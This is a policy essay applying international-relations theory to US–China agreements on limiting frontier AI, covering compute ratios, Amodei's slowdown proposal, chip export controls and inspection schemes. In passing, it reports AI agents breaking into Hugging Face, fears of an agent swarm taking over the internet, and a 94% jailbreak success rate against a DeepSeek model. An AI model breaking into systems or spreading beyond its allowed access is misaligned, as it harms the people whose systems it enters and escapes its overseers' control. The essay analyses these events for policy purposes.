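All three limits would leave the United States with a smaller advantage than it could otherwise expect, so on this measure it is the United States that has a relative-gains reason to object. Even the freeze, which would keep the present ratio, would have this effect because the United States is building AI faster than China. The Soviets similarly gave up more under the SALT I freeze because they were the ones still building.

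The United States would lose the most under an equal ceiling. Under a ceiling of one million, SpaceX would have to switch off about a third of Colossus 2, while Huawei could make Horinger twelve times bigger. A ceiling of ten million would require no cuts, but an American company would reach it in about a year and a half at the recent pace, while Horinger would need more than ten years at the pace Epoch projects.

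The effect of a limit also depends on whether it is measured in electricity, computing or chips. Horinger runs on about 170 megawatts. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (Epoch AI, 2026) puts Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts, though Epoch estimates 1,246 elsewhere. Colossus 2 therefore gets roughly two and a half to three times as much computing from each megawatt. Under an equal ceiling on electricity, the United States would keep an advantage of about that size, whereas an equal ceiling on computing could eventually remove its advantage. A limit on the number of chips would favor the United States even more than one on electricity if companies could replace old chips with new ones. Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in June that Nvidia's best chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027.

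Beijing's objection to a freeze would be about how long it lasted. Epoch AI expects Huawei to have far more of the memory that AI chips need by 2028, but it also expects Nvidia's chips to get more computing from the same amount of memory. Its figures imply that Nvidia's lead in output would shrink from roughly 200 times Huawei's in 2026 to roughly 100 times in 2028. Huawei's main hope of closing the gap in the chips themselves is a way of stacking circuits vertically, and the first AI chip to use it isn't due until 2030. A two-year freeze would therefore block little that China could otherwise have built, but a ten-year freeze might stop China just as its chips were catching up.

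If both countries halved their computing power, the ratio would stay at 18 to 1 and the gap would also halve. Equal percentage cuts may be unfair, however, if training a leading model requires a minimum amount of computing power. If the minimum were 60,000, for instance, Horinger would fall below it while Colossus 2 stayed far above. If each halving instead reduces a developer's capability by about the same amount, the two sides would lose equally.

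Comparing the two countries' largest sites exaggerates the American advantage, because China's computing power is more spread out and some of it is abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent remotely. That is about an eighth of the world's total, so all other countries combined have only about seven times as much. A limit on sites inside China would not cover the rented chips, so Washington has a reason to want limits on companies as well as sites.

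The gap between models is much smaller than the gap between data centres. Horinger has about as much computing power as the world's largest AI data centre had more than two years earlier, in August 2024. But Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that China's best models were "several months or more" behind the American frontier, and the later forecast that raised concerns about a widening gap put it at nine months at most. Chinese companies have evidently built good models with less hardware, partly by learning from American ones. A limit on hardware may therefore shift the odds less than the ratios in the table suggest.

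A limit on what models can do would narrow the American lead over China. If the two countries agreed that nobody would build anything more capable than today's best model, American companies would have to stop at once, while Chinese companies could continue for several months until they caught up. A pause by everyone would preserve the gap better, but only if Chinese developers also stopped learning from models that American companies had already released.

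Either kind of limit would also shift the competition from developing AI to using it. The education writer Bauschard (2026) points out in *The Race to What?* that the country with the best model need not be the one that uses AI in the most factories, vehicles and hospitals. Chan describes Chinese programmes, such as the "AI Plus" initiative, that aim to put AI into manufacturing, health care and government services. If frontier development stopped, China could continue this work with the models it had. A limit on development would then restrict the United States in the area where it is strongest and leave China free to compete in adoption, its own strength.

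These ratios are not probabilities of winning, but a freeze that kept an 18-to-1 advantage in hardware could plausibly leave the American odds of winning above the 59% in the example, in which case a fearful US government could accept it. An equal ceiling on capability probably could not keep the odds that high.

### Amodei's proposal and Beijing's reply

Dario Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, is the most prominent recent proposal for a limit that includes China. Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed by the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, and feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet. Under his proposal, companies could continue training models but would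 take enough time to make them safe and let outsiders confirm it.

He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading AI company gives independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with help from their governments where the law makes this difficult.
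3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

As Bauschard summarises the essay, companies in democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over Chinese projects. If they slowed by more, China could pull ahead, and Amodei thinks it might then be able to "militarily dominate democracies". In the race model's terms, he gives a Chinese win an e close to 1. He also expects Chinese projects to be less careful, which would be a reason to care who wins even if e were zero.

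Amodei believes that "an extra year or two" would greatly reduce the risk, but America's lead is probably less than a year. He therefore wants to enlarge it by keeping the restrictions on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment and by cracking down on distillation. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes his prediction that these measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". In May, Anthropic had published a paper describing how democracies could secure a "commanding lead" by 2028. The Decoder reports that Anthropic had in mind a lead of 12 to 24 months, which would be enough to allow for the extra year or two.

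Amodei asked for Chinese cooperation in the same essay, and Chinese commentators quickly noticed the tension. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms analyst, told the Global Times that it was contradictory to say a global slowdown needed China while trying to hold China back. The newspaper's editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and said its real aim was "to attempt to curb China's AI development", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI as ‘Cold War’* (2026). Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought Amodei was protecting his company from cheaper Chinese open models. Anthropic would benefit from restrictions on its Chinese competitors, which is a good reason to examine Amodei's argument closely but doesn't refute it.

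The Chinese government was more careful than the newspaper. When foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun condemned fearmongering on 14 September, he also said that everyone should promote AI development "for good and for all", according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). When a journalist asked him the next day about the calls for a slowdown, Guo replied that because AI was developing so fast, governments should "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control", according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). He added that no single country or company could find effective solutions alone, and that the United Nations should be the main channel.

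In the remarks Xinhua reported, Guo neither accepted nor rejected a slowdown. Little can be inferred from this, because Amodei runs a company and could not offer Beijing anything on Washington's behalf. President Trump had dismissed the idea the day before Guo's first reply. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, reported that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, had also ruled out a moratorium because China would gain from it. The Chinese experts Qi interviewed thought that Amodei and Johnson both wanted to contain China and differed only about how.

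Some of Amodei's Western critics made the opposite complaint. In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) thought the slowdown would help Beijing, whereas the Global Times was worried about the plan's chip restrictions. Slowing American companies would help China catch up and the chip restrictions would push it back, so whether China would gain overall depends on which effect is larger.

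Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society raised the Chinese side of the problem in ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), asking, if Washington wants cooperation on safety while restricting China's access to computing, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

In the worked example, with e at 1, the follower can expect 0.24 from racing and 0.29 from a limit that keeps the odds at 70 to 30. This suggests that Beijing would gain from such a limit even with the restrictions in place. But if Washington used the restrictions to raise its own odds to 80% while the limit was in force, Beijing could expect only 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19 and should refuse the limit.

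That changes if the restrictions would have the same effect without an agreement. Racing would then be worth 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 to Beijing, so an agreement worth 0.19 would be an improvement. It is therefore consistent to ask for cooperation while restricting chips, provided Beijing believes the restrictions will stay whatever it does. If it thinks it can bargain them away, it has a reason to hold out.

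In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November, Amodei (2026) again calls for coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". He still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

### Does a lead make agreement easier?

Amodei's plan assumes that a larger American lead would be good for safety. It would give American companies more time to be careful on their own, as the race model implies. It is less clear whether it would also help Washington reach an agreement with Beijing.

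The usual argument is that a country far behind will accept worse terms because it has more to gain from stopping the race. In the example, the follower does accept worse terms as the lead grows. With odds of 90 to 10 and an e of 1, it should accept a limit that leaves the leader with up to a 92% chance of winning, compared with 75% when the odds were 70 to 30. But the leader also demands more, and now needs at least a 76% chance, compared with 59%. The range of terms both would accept is still about 16 percentage points wide, so the larger lead changes the terms of a possible agreement but doesn't make one any more likely.

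A large lead may even reduce the room for agreement. In the race model, a leader that is well ahead can take more precautions without an agreement. If racing were already 90% safe, a limit that made it 95% safe would add less, and the 16 points would shrink to about five. Anthropic warned in its paper that a neck-and-neck race would erode safety standards. That is probably right, but it also means an agreement would benefit both countries most when they are close.

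A government that is behind has good reason to fear that a limit will keep it behind, and history gives some support to this. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with nuclear weapons, proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan. It would have given up its bombs only after inspections and controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, rejected the plan and tested its own bomb in 1949. The two countries did not agree to limit their long-range missiles until 1972, when their forces were roughly equal. Stalin had other reasons to refuse the Baruch Plan, including a dislike of foreign inspectors, so the case doesn't prove that the American lead caused the refusal.

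A government falling further behind may also decide to act before it is too late. Bauschard writes that an overwhelming American lead could look to Beijing "like a closing window", and cites a 2025 warning that China might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it thought American companies were close to human-level AI. A lead meant to buy time for safety would then have made a war more likely.

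China has reasons both to talk and to wait, because it is short of chips but close enough to the United States to hope to catch up. Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, told a defence conference in Beijing in September that AI was an area where the two countries "should go ahead and build up" their dialogue, as ABC News reported. But some Chinese observers think that Washington negotiates only when its lead is small. Anyone who believes this should expect China to get better terms later if it keeps catching up.

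In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the forecaster Lifland (2026) thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than any realistic American lead would allow, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. He proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume research as slowly as they could without losing.

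Such a pause would be more convincing than a statement because the United States would give up some of its lead. A three-month pause would cut a nine-month lead to about six months if Chinese companies continued at full speed. If China wanted only to catch up, it would welcome the extra time and might prolong the talks to get more, so Washington would have to decide in advance when to end the pause.

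## How institutionalists answer the relative-gains objection

If Washington paused first, as Lifland suggests, it would need some reason to think that Beijing would follow and keep its word. Institutionalists have worked on this problem since the 1980s, most famously in Robert Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984) and in *Achieving Cooperation Under Anarchy* (1985), which Keohane wrote with the political scientist Robert Axelrod. Both works argue that selfish states can keep agreements without a world government if they expect to deal with each other again, respond in kind to good and bad behaviour, and can find out what the other side has done.

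### When keeping an agreement pays

Axelrod ran a tournament in which computer programs played the prisoner's dilemma against one another repeatedly. The winner, Tit for Tat, cooperated in the first round and then copied its opponent's last move, so it kept cooperating with programs that did the same and retaliated against those that cheated. But Tit for Tat can only draw with a given opponent or lose narrowly, and it won the tournament by adding up good scores against many opponents. A realist could fairly object that this result offers little reassurance to a state with one great rival.

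A short calculation shows when cooperation pays. In the version of the game described earlier, each state loses 1 per round if both cooperate and 5 if both defect, while a lone defector loses nothing and its victim loses 10. Suppose each state cooperates until the other cheats, and never again after that. Let δ be the weight a state gives to the next round compared with this one, which is low if the state is impatient or thinks the relationship may soon end. A state that always cooperates loses

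1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ)

A state that cheats loses nothing in this round and 5 in every later one, for a total of 5δ/(1 − δ), where δ is the weight it gives next year's losses relative to this year's. If δ is above 0.2, cooperating leads to a smaller total loss, so the state should keep its word.

That assumes the victim notices the cheating at once. If it takes n rounds to notice, the cheater loses nothing during those rounds, and cooperation is better than cheating only if δⁿ is above 0.2.

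| Rounds before the other side notices | δ above which cooperation pays |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 0.82 |

Institutionalists care so much about information because inspectors and reporting rules shorten the delay in detecting cheating, which makes cooperation sensible for less patient governments. Regular meetings can also raise δ, because a government that expects to negotiate again next year has more to lose by cheating.

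In military matters, though, the victim of cheating may not survive to retaliate. Mearsheimer notes that institutionalists had raised this problem themselves. Suppose δ is 0.7 and cheating has some chance of permanently knocking out the victim, after which the cheater loses nothing more. Cheating is then worthwhile if that chance is above 71%. If victory were also worth 10 to the winner in every later round, the threshold would fall to 24%. No state could win outright by failing to report an AI incident, so the threat of retaliation should be enough to deter that. It might not deter a state from breaking a cap on development if a few months of secret progress could produce a decisive lead.

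### The exchange of 1994–95

Mearsheimer agreed with the institutionalists in 1994 that cheating can be a serious barrier to cooperation. But he charged that they had ignored another barrier, concern about relative gains. In their prisoner's dilemma, each state wants the best result for itself and doesn't care how the other does, so the analysis excludes relative gains from the start. He also thought they could not avoid the problem by limiting the theory to economics, because a state's military strength depends heavily on the size of its economy.

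Mearsheimer had some evidence for the relative-gains objection. The political scientist Stephen Krasner had found that governments negotiating over international communications were remarkably unconcerned about cheating but deeply worried about who would gain more. Grieco and Mastanduno had reached similar conclusions about trade. Keohane had admitted to "a major mistake" in paying too little attention to how states divide the gains. Mearsheimer was also unimpressed by Keohane's own case study, the International Energy Agency, which Western oil importers set up in 1974. By Keohane's account, its efforts in the 1979 oil crisis were a "fiasco", and it had only a minor success the following year.

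Keohane and Martin replied in 1995 that the useful question was when relative gains matter. Powell and Snidal had shown that the answer depends on the military situation and the number of states. Mearsheimer had written that states "must be motivated primarily by relative gains concerns", but Keohane and Martin pointed out that he later allowed for exceptions, such as when both sides have nuclear forces that would survive an attack.

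Institutionalists also distinguished the problem of cheating from the problem of choosing how to cooperate, which would remain even if every state were honest. Two states can usually cooperate in several ways, and each may prefer a different one. An institution can help by making one arrangement the obvious choice. It can also publish information about who is gaining what, such as how much each member of an alliance spends on its armed forces, to reassure states that the gains will even out over time.

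The claim about information is their most direct answer to Grieco, but it is only partly right. Suppose an agreement would bring the United States 25 and China either 20 or 60, with equal probability, and that Washington's k is 1. If Washington assumes the worst, it values the agreement at 25 − 35 = −10 and refuses, but it would sign if an institution showed that China's gain was 20. If Washington instead goes by the average of 40, it values the agreement at 25 − 15 = 10 and signs, unless it learns that the true figure is 60. Information about gains therefore helps most when governments assume the worst, as realists expect them to.

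In *A Realist Reply* (1995), Mearsheimer said that Keohane and Martin had conceded the argument. If military technology and the number of great powers determine when relative gains matter, he reasoned, then the explanation is realist, and institutionalism has become realism under another name. This is a fair comment on Powell and Snidal, neither of whom discussed what institutions add. It is less fair to the argument that institutions supply information, because a government can't infer from the distribution of power how much its partner will gain from a particular deal. But Keohane and Martin acknowledged that researchers still had to find out when institutions can supply information good enough to settle disputes over gains.

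Neither side had strong evidence. Keohane and Martin observed that governments were putting money and effort into expanding NATO and the European Union, although Mearsheimer had predicted in 1990 that both would weaken. This counts against his prediction, but the members were friends, so it is weak evidence about rivals. Mearsheimer's evidence has a different weakness, which Fearon identified in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*. Governments that expect the other side to cheat undetected have no reason to negotiate seriously. Anyone who studies serious negotiations will therefore find little worry about cheating, even if that worry prevents many other negotiations from starting.

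### Dividing the gains more evenly

According to Fearon, a worry about relative gains can block a deal only if the two states cannot divide the benefits in a way that preserves their current balance of power. He complained that realists had not explained why states would be unable to do this. States have at least four ways to even out the gains, and each addresses a different part of the realist objection.

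The simplest answer is a side payment, in which the state that gains more directly reduces its advantage by giving part of its gain to the other. Keohane thought that organisations dealing with many subjects make such payments easier to arrange. In AI, the usual proposal is benefit sharing, in which a country that accepts a limit receives part of what advanced AI produces. It might receive money, access to the other side's models, or the chips and knowledge to build its own.

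The form of compensation matters because the recipient could convert it to military use. In the 1950s Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor for peaceful purposes, and the United States supplied heavy water for it. India used plutonium from that reactor in its first nuclear test in 1974. Chips would carry a similar risk. Access to an American model over the internet would be safer for Washington, but Beijing would value it less because Washington could cut it off. Medical uses of AI may be the best option, since they are worth a lot to the recipient and add little to its military strength.

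States can also link one issue to another. Suppose one agreement would bring the United States 10 and China 20, and a second would bring them 20 and 10. If both have a k of 1.5, Washington values the first at 10 − (1.5 × 10) = −5 and refuses it, and Beijing refuses the second for the same reason. If they sign both together, each gains 30 and neither gains more than the other.

Lisa Martin studied a bargain from the Falklands War of 1982. Britain wanted the other members of the European Community to keep up sanctions on Argentina once the fighting had started, and in return it made concessions on the Community's budget and farm policy. Martin concluded that the Community had made this bargain easier. Mearsheimer objected that no one's vital interests were at stake and that Britain could have struck the same bargain without the Community. He is probably right that it was an easy case. Trading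 cooperation on AI safety for looser chip controls, as Beijing has sought to do, would be much harder, because chips add more to military power than safety does. Lower tariffs on ordinary goods would be less dangerous for Washington to offer.

Another drawback of linking issues is that a quarrel over one can disrupt cooperation on the others. When Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China suspended talks on climate change and several military channels. QOSHE's *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), a repost of a Foreign Affairs essay, therefore recommends narrow talks on AI risks, separate from the ups and downs of the wider relationship. That would protect the talks but give negotiators fewer ways to compensate whichever side gained less.

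In a staged exchange, the two sides trade in small steps. Suppose each has something worth 100 to the other and would lose 40 by handing it over. If they trade everything at once and one side cheats, the cheater gains 100 and the victim loses 40, a gap of 140. If they trade in ten equal steps, the first betrayal creates a gap of only 14, and the cheater gives up the net gain of 6 from each remaining step. Staging is mainly a remedy for cheating, but it also lets a government that sees its partner pulling ahead stop before the gap gets too large.

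Shared testing would suit this approach. The essay reposted by QOSHE proposes that the two countries discuss how to test AI but keep their findings private. They could begin with how to organise red teams, groups that attack a model's safeguards to find its weaknesses, and then discuss how to run laboratory studies safely. In those studies, researchers use harmless substitutes to measure whether a model helps people make dangerous substances. The two countries could also compare tools that filter a model's answers from outside, but they would not discuss methods that depend on its inner workings.

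Chinese developers might gain more than American ones from advice on safeguards. In US government tests of a DeepSeek model from 2025, standard tricks for getting round safeguards produced harmful answers 94% of the time, compared with 8% for similar American models. But Americans would be among the victims if someone misused a Chinese model, so they would also gain from making it harder to misuse. Whether the United States should accept these unequal gains depends on how much the advice would also help Chinese developers make their models more capable.

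Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, thinks that tests of AI models will eventually have to work across borders, because companies offer their models everywhere. That would mostly require technical standards that both countries accept. But he warns that many dangerous uses of AI are useful to armies and spies, and he doubts that either country would give up using AI to find unknown software flaws or to recruit agents. Tests of whether a model could help a terrorist make a pathogen are therefore a better subject for agreement than tests of its hacking ability.

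Gene editing offers a hopeful precedent for common standards. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited. After an international outcry, China punished him, outlawed unauthorised editing of this kind and brought many of its rules, at least on paper, into line with those of Europe and North America. China needed no treaty or side payment to do this. But it gave up little by banning the practice, whereas a strict safety rule for AI could delay its companies' work by months.

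Review clauses deal with uncertainty about who will gain more later. The 1972 treaty on missile defences required a review every five years and let either side leave at six months' notice, as the United States did in 2002. A limit on computing power could lapse after two years unless both governments renewed it, which would ease Beijing's worry about a long freeze.

The drawback is that the parties have less future cooperation to protect. Suppose a patient government has a δ of 0.9 but thinks the agreement has only a 70% chance of surviving from one round to the next. Its effective δ is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. This is below the table's limit of 0.67 for cheating that goes unnoticed for four rounds, so in that case the government should now cheat.

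### Holding out for better terms

Fearon agreed with Axelrod and Keohane that agreements are easier to enforce when states expect to deal with each other for a long time. But he pointed out that states must first agree on terms, and the longer an agreement will last, the more reason they have to hold out for better ones.

His model has two stages. In the first, the states choose between two possible deals. Both prefer either deal to none, but each prefers a different one, and both lose something every day they go without a deal. The first to give in gets the deal it likes less. In the second stage, they play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each could cheat on the deal they chose.

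In one of Fearon's examples, each deal's value is measured against having no agreement, and a state's favourite deal is worth 20% more to it than the other. The table applies his formula to governments that discount future benefits by different amounts. The table shows the slowest outcome the model allows, so agreement could come sooner.

| Discount per year | Average delay | Chance of agreement within a year |
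|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6 months | 86% |
| 10% | 1 year | 63% |
| 5% | 2 years | 39% |
| 2% | 5 years | 18% |

The governments that would be best at keeping an agreement are therefore the slowest to reach one. If going without an agreement did twice as much harm, the average delay at a 10% discount would fall from a year to six months. Better evidence that AI is dangerous would therefore speed up an agreement in this model, even if it didn't make the two governments trust each other more.

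Fearon used the model to explain why the United States and the Soviet Union did so little to limit arms in the 1950s. In 1955 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, which gave the United States bargaining power that "should not be cheaply relinquished". Dulles thought the arms race was expensive but expected the Soviets to give in first. Americans who expect their lead in chips to grow could make the same argument about AI. The Soviet Union eventually gave way on many points, but only in the late 1980s, after both sides had built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons.

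A believable deadline can shorten the wait. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, governments largely ignored the deadlines they set for themselves, but made the decisive concessions in May 1967, shortly before American negotiators' authority from Congress to cut tariffs expired. In talks among many countries, a state that holds out also risks the others reaching a deal without it. That risk won't put much pressure on Washington or Beijing, because a limit on frontier AI would achieve little without both of them.

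The model also gives a practical reason to divide gains fairly. Fearon found that lopsided agreements are harder to enforce, because the side with the worse terms loses less if the agreement collapses. If American negotiators pushed Beijing into a very one-sided limit, the United States might later have to spend much more on inspections to keep it in force.

### Reporting and inspection

Rivals can share some information without giving much away. Since 2019 the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have held twelve rounds of talks on AI and security. They have also published a glossary that gives American and Chinese definitions of the same terms side by side. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) argues that the talks continued through a trade war and two changes of president partly because private foundations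 paid for them. The talks are some evidence that repeated contact can continue despite disputes. Like the Falklands bargain, though, they require little of either side, and by the essay's own account such research rarely reaches policymakers.

Incident reporting would be a slightly harder test of institutionalist ideas. Each government could share reports only as long as the other did, and could check the reports it received against what its own companies had seen. If China reported three incidents in a year and American companies found signs of ten, Washington would know how far to rely on the channel. Such reporting makes a government less likely to assume the worst about an accident, but it does nothing about a rival's larger gain.

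The most serious difficulty arises with a limit on development, which requires much more information. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that inspection has to reveal enough to prove that a state is complying, but not so much that it endangers that state's security. Often no form of inspection does both. Suppose an agreement is worth 20 to each state, and neither will sign without at least an 80% chance of catching a violation. Counting data centres from outside would catch 30% of violations and give away secrets worth 2. Reading the training code would catch 95% but give away secrets worth 30, more than the agreement itself. Unless someone invents a method that catches enough violations while giving away less, the states will keep competing even though both would prefer a limit.

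Coe and Vaynman found this problem in Iraq after the Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War. They estimate that these three cases account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. The fear was sometimes reasonable. Newspapers reported in 1999 that American intelligence had used the UN inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's government.

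The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev expressed the same worry to the American diplomat Averell Harriman, in an exchange Fearon quotes. Harriman had promised that inspectors would not spy. Khrushchev answered that if there is cheese in a room, "You can't stop the mouse from going for the cheese." The two countries spent six years arguing over a ban on all nuclear tests, and the number of inspections on Soviet soil was a major obstacle. In 1963 they settled for banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could detect from outside the other's territory. Satellites later eased the problem for missiles by letting each country count the other's launchers without sending inspectors, and this technology did more than trust to make the SALT I limits possible.

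AI makes the trade-off worse in one respect. An inspector who examines a training run may learn how to build the model, whereas looking into a missile silo doesn't teach an inspector how to build the missile. The side with the better methods has more to lose, so inspection can itself give the side that is behind a relative gain. Bucknall and colleagues rated verification among the safer subjects for joint research, but letting a rival inspect one's best model is much riskier than developing the inspection method together.

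Researchers have recently looked for ways to let inspectors check a claim without seeing the information behind it. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent approaches. One uses security features built into AI chips, two attach separate monitoring devices to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower protections. If several are used together, none has to be very intrusive. If each had only a 40% chance of catching a violation, and their failures were unrelated, all six together would have about a 95% chance of catching it.

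A check on computing use could work roughly as follows:

1. A recorder on the data centre's cables stores a digital fingerprint of the data passing through. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if the data change, but nobody can work backwards from it to the data.
2. The developer declares what it used the chips for.
3. Inspectors pick a few moments at random, and the developer repeats those pieces of work on a sealed computer that both sides have examined.
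4. The sealed computer reports only whether the fingerprints match and whether the work was within the rules.

The inspectors never see the model, and they need to check very little of the work. If a developer hid forbidden training in 5% of its computing, 50 random checks would have a 92% chance of hitting it. At 1%, inspectors would need about 230 checks for a 90% chance.

Such schemes depend on equipment that both sides trust, and each country designs its own chips. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" in its H20 chip, after American lawmakers proposed requiring exported chips to report their location. Nvidia denied that the chip had any. The dispute suggests that Beijing would object to controls built into American chips, and Washington would presumably object to controls in Huawei's. A separate device that engineers from both countries could take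 apart would be easier to accept. Baker and colleagues warned that many of the technologies they describe still had to be built or tested against a determined cheat.

A recorder also can't detect a data centre that nobody has declared. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher and colleagues, therefore proposes tracking chips as well as checking how they are used. The proposed agreement would also ban some research into more efficient methods, because these could eventually make small, hidden projects dangerous. That ban would be the hardest part to verify, since research may need only a few people and a modest number of chips. Verification would probably require interviews with scientists and other intrusive checks, which brings back the problem Coe and Vaynman describe.

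Even perfect verification would address only the fear of cheating, not the worry about relative gains. But with reliable counts of chips, the two governments could set a limit that preserved an agreed ratio of computing power, and correct it at each review if one side was gaining. This is close to what Keohane and Martin had in mind in 1995. The governments would still have to agree on the ratio, and Fearon's model suggests that they would argue over it longer if they expected it to last.

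## What Washington and Beijing have agreed and refused on AI

Washington and Beijing have not begun to negotiate a ratio of computing power. Their record on AI so far consists mostly of American restrictions on chip sales and a few joint statements. In September 2026 they added a dialogue and plans for an incident channel. How strongly this record supports or undercuts each theory depends on what that theory predicts.

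### What each theory predicts

| Theory | Should appear | Should not appear | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative-gains argument | Deals with roughly equal gains, or with compensation for the side that gains less | Deals that clearly help the rival more | A state knowingly gives its rival the larger gain in something with military uses |
| Offensive realism | Narrow deals that leave the balance of power alone, alongside efforts to widen any lead | Limits that shrink the leader's advantage | A great power gives up a lead it could have kept |
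| Defensive realism | Restraint that each side can check | Restraint that leaves a state badly exposed if its rival cheats | Both sides keep refusing cheap, checkable limits that would make them safer |
| Institutionalism | Regular meetings that produce definitions and reporting rules | Lasting agreements without any way to tell who is keeping them | Both sides see a common danger, but their talks lapse or stay empty for years |

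All four theories allow for an incident channel, so its existence is weak evidence for any one of them over the others. Suppose someone thinks realism and institutionalism are equally likely to be true, and that an incident channel had an 80% chance of appearing under realism and 90% under institutionalism (these numbers are invented). Seeing the channel should raise their confidence in institutionalism only from 50% to 53%. A cap on frontier AI would be much stronger evidence. If it had a 2% chance under realism and 10% under institutionalism, seeing one should raise that confidence from 50% to 83%. But not seeing one should lower it only to 48%, so the absence of a cap is weak evidence for realism.

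Chip sales are a better test because the chips have obvious military uses and both governments have repeatedly had to make decisions about them.

### Chip controls since 2022

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. It had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead in sensitive technologies. Three weeks later the Commerce Department began to require licences for exports to China of the best AI chips and the equipment for making them.

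| Date | American decision |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricts Nvidia's best AI chips, the A100 and H100 |
| October 2023 | Adds the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had designed to fit within the first rules |
| December 2024 | Adds the fast memory that AI chips need |
| April 2025 | Requires a licence for the H20, a much weaker chip made for China |
| August 2025 | Allows H20 sales in return for 15% of the revenue |
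| December 2025 | Announces that it will allow sales of the much stronger H200 for a 25% share |
| November 2026 | Tightens access again, including to chips that Chinese companies rent abroad |

Sullivan's aim is close to offensive realism, since a government that only wanted to avoid falling behind could have settled for a fixed lead. The 2022 controls come closer than anything else in the record to a refusal on relative-gains grounds. Both countries lost something, since Nvidia lost sales and China lost chips. American officials justified the controls by citing China's military uses of the chips, which is the conversion step in the argument.

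The later decisions fit much less well. Within eight months, Washington went from blocking the H20 to approving the H200, which has more than six times the computing power. Suppose a batch of either chip is worth 10 to the United States and 30 to China. In Grieco's formula, refusing the sale implies a k above 0.5 and approving it implies a k below 0.5. Nothing obvious happened between April and December 2025 to make China less frightening. The government's share of the revenue doesn't explain the change either, because it moves money from Nvidia to the US Treasury and narrows the gap with China only if Nvidia raises its prices.

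A realist could answer that Washington had changed its estimate of China's gain. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, argued in July 2025 that selling weaker chips would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. If so, each sale would also slow Huawei's growth, and China's long-term gain would be smaller than it looked. That argument is coherent for the H20 but weaker for the H200, which Chinese companies could use to train much better models straight away.

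China has bought few of them. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of "a paucity of orders" for the H200 and thought the Chinese were trying to build up their own chip industry. Chinese regulators had been discouraging companies from buying some of Nvidia's chips since 2025. Beijing was turning down chips that would have helped it, which fits Waltz's point that states fear becoming dependent on a partner, but a wish to protect Huawei from competition could also explain the policy.

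On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened the rules again. The new measures also covered overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. The following week the department put Megaspeed and other South-East Asian companies, one of them linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, on its export blacklist, according to Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026). The H200 remained the most advanced chip that Chinese companies could buy under licence.

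### Statements and talks before 2026

China and the United States were among the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023. In 2024, each co-sponsored the other's UN General Assembly resolution on AI. None of these texts required either government to change what it built, so neither risked anything by supporting them.

The Geneva meeting in May 2024 ended without a joint statement, and the two sides did not hold another round. This is a poor result for institutionalists, who expect the benefits of meeting to come from repetition, though a single meeting is a weak test of their theory.

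In November 2024, at a meeting in Peru, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the commitment. Each would suffer if software started a nuclear war, so the gains are about as equal as they can be, and the agreement is consistent with every theory in the table. However, neither side can check whether the other is keeping the commitment. A defensive realist would expect such a promise to last only because neither government wants to break it. Biden left office two months later, and the two governments did not build on the statement.

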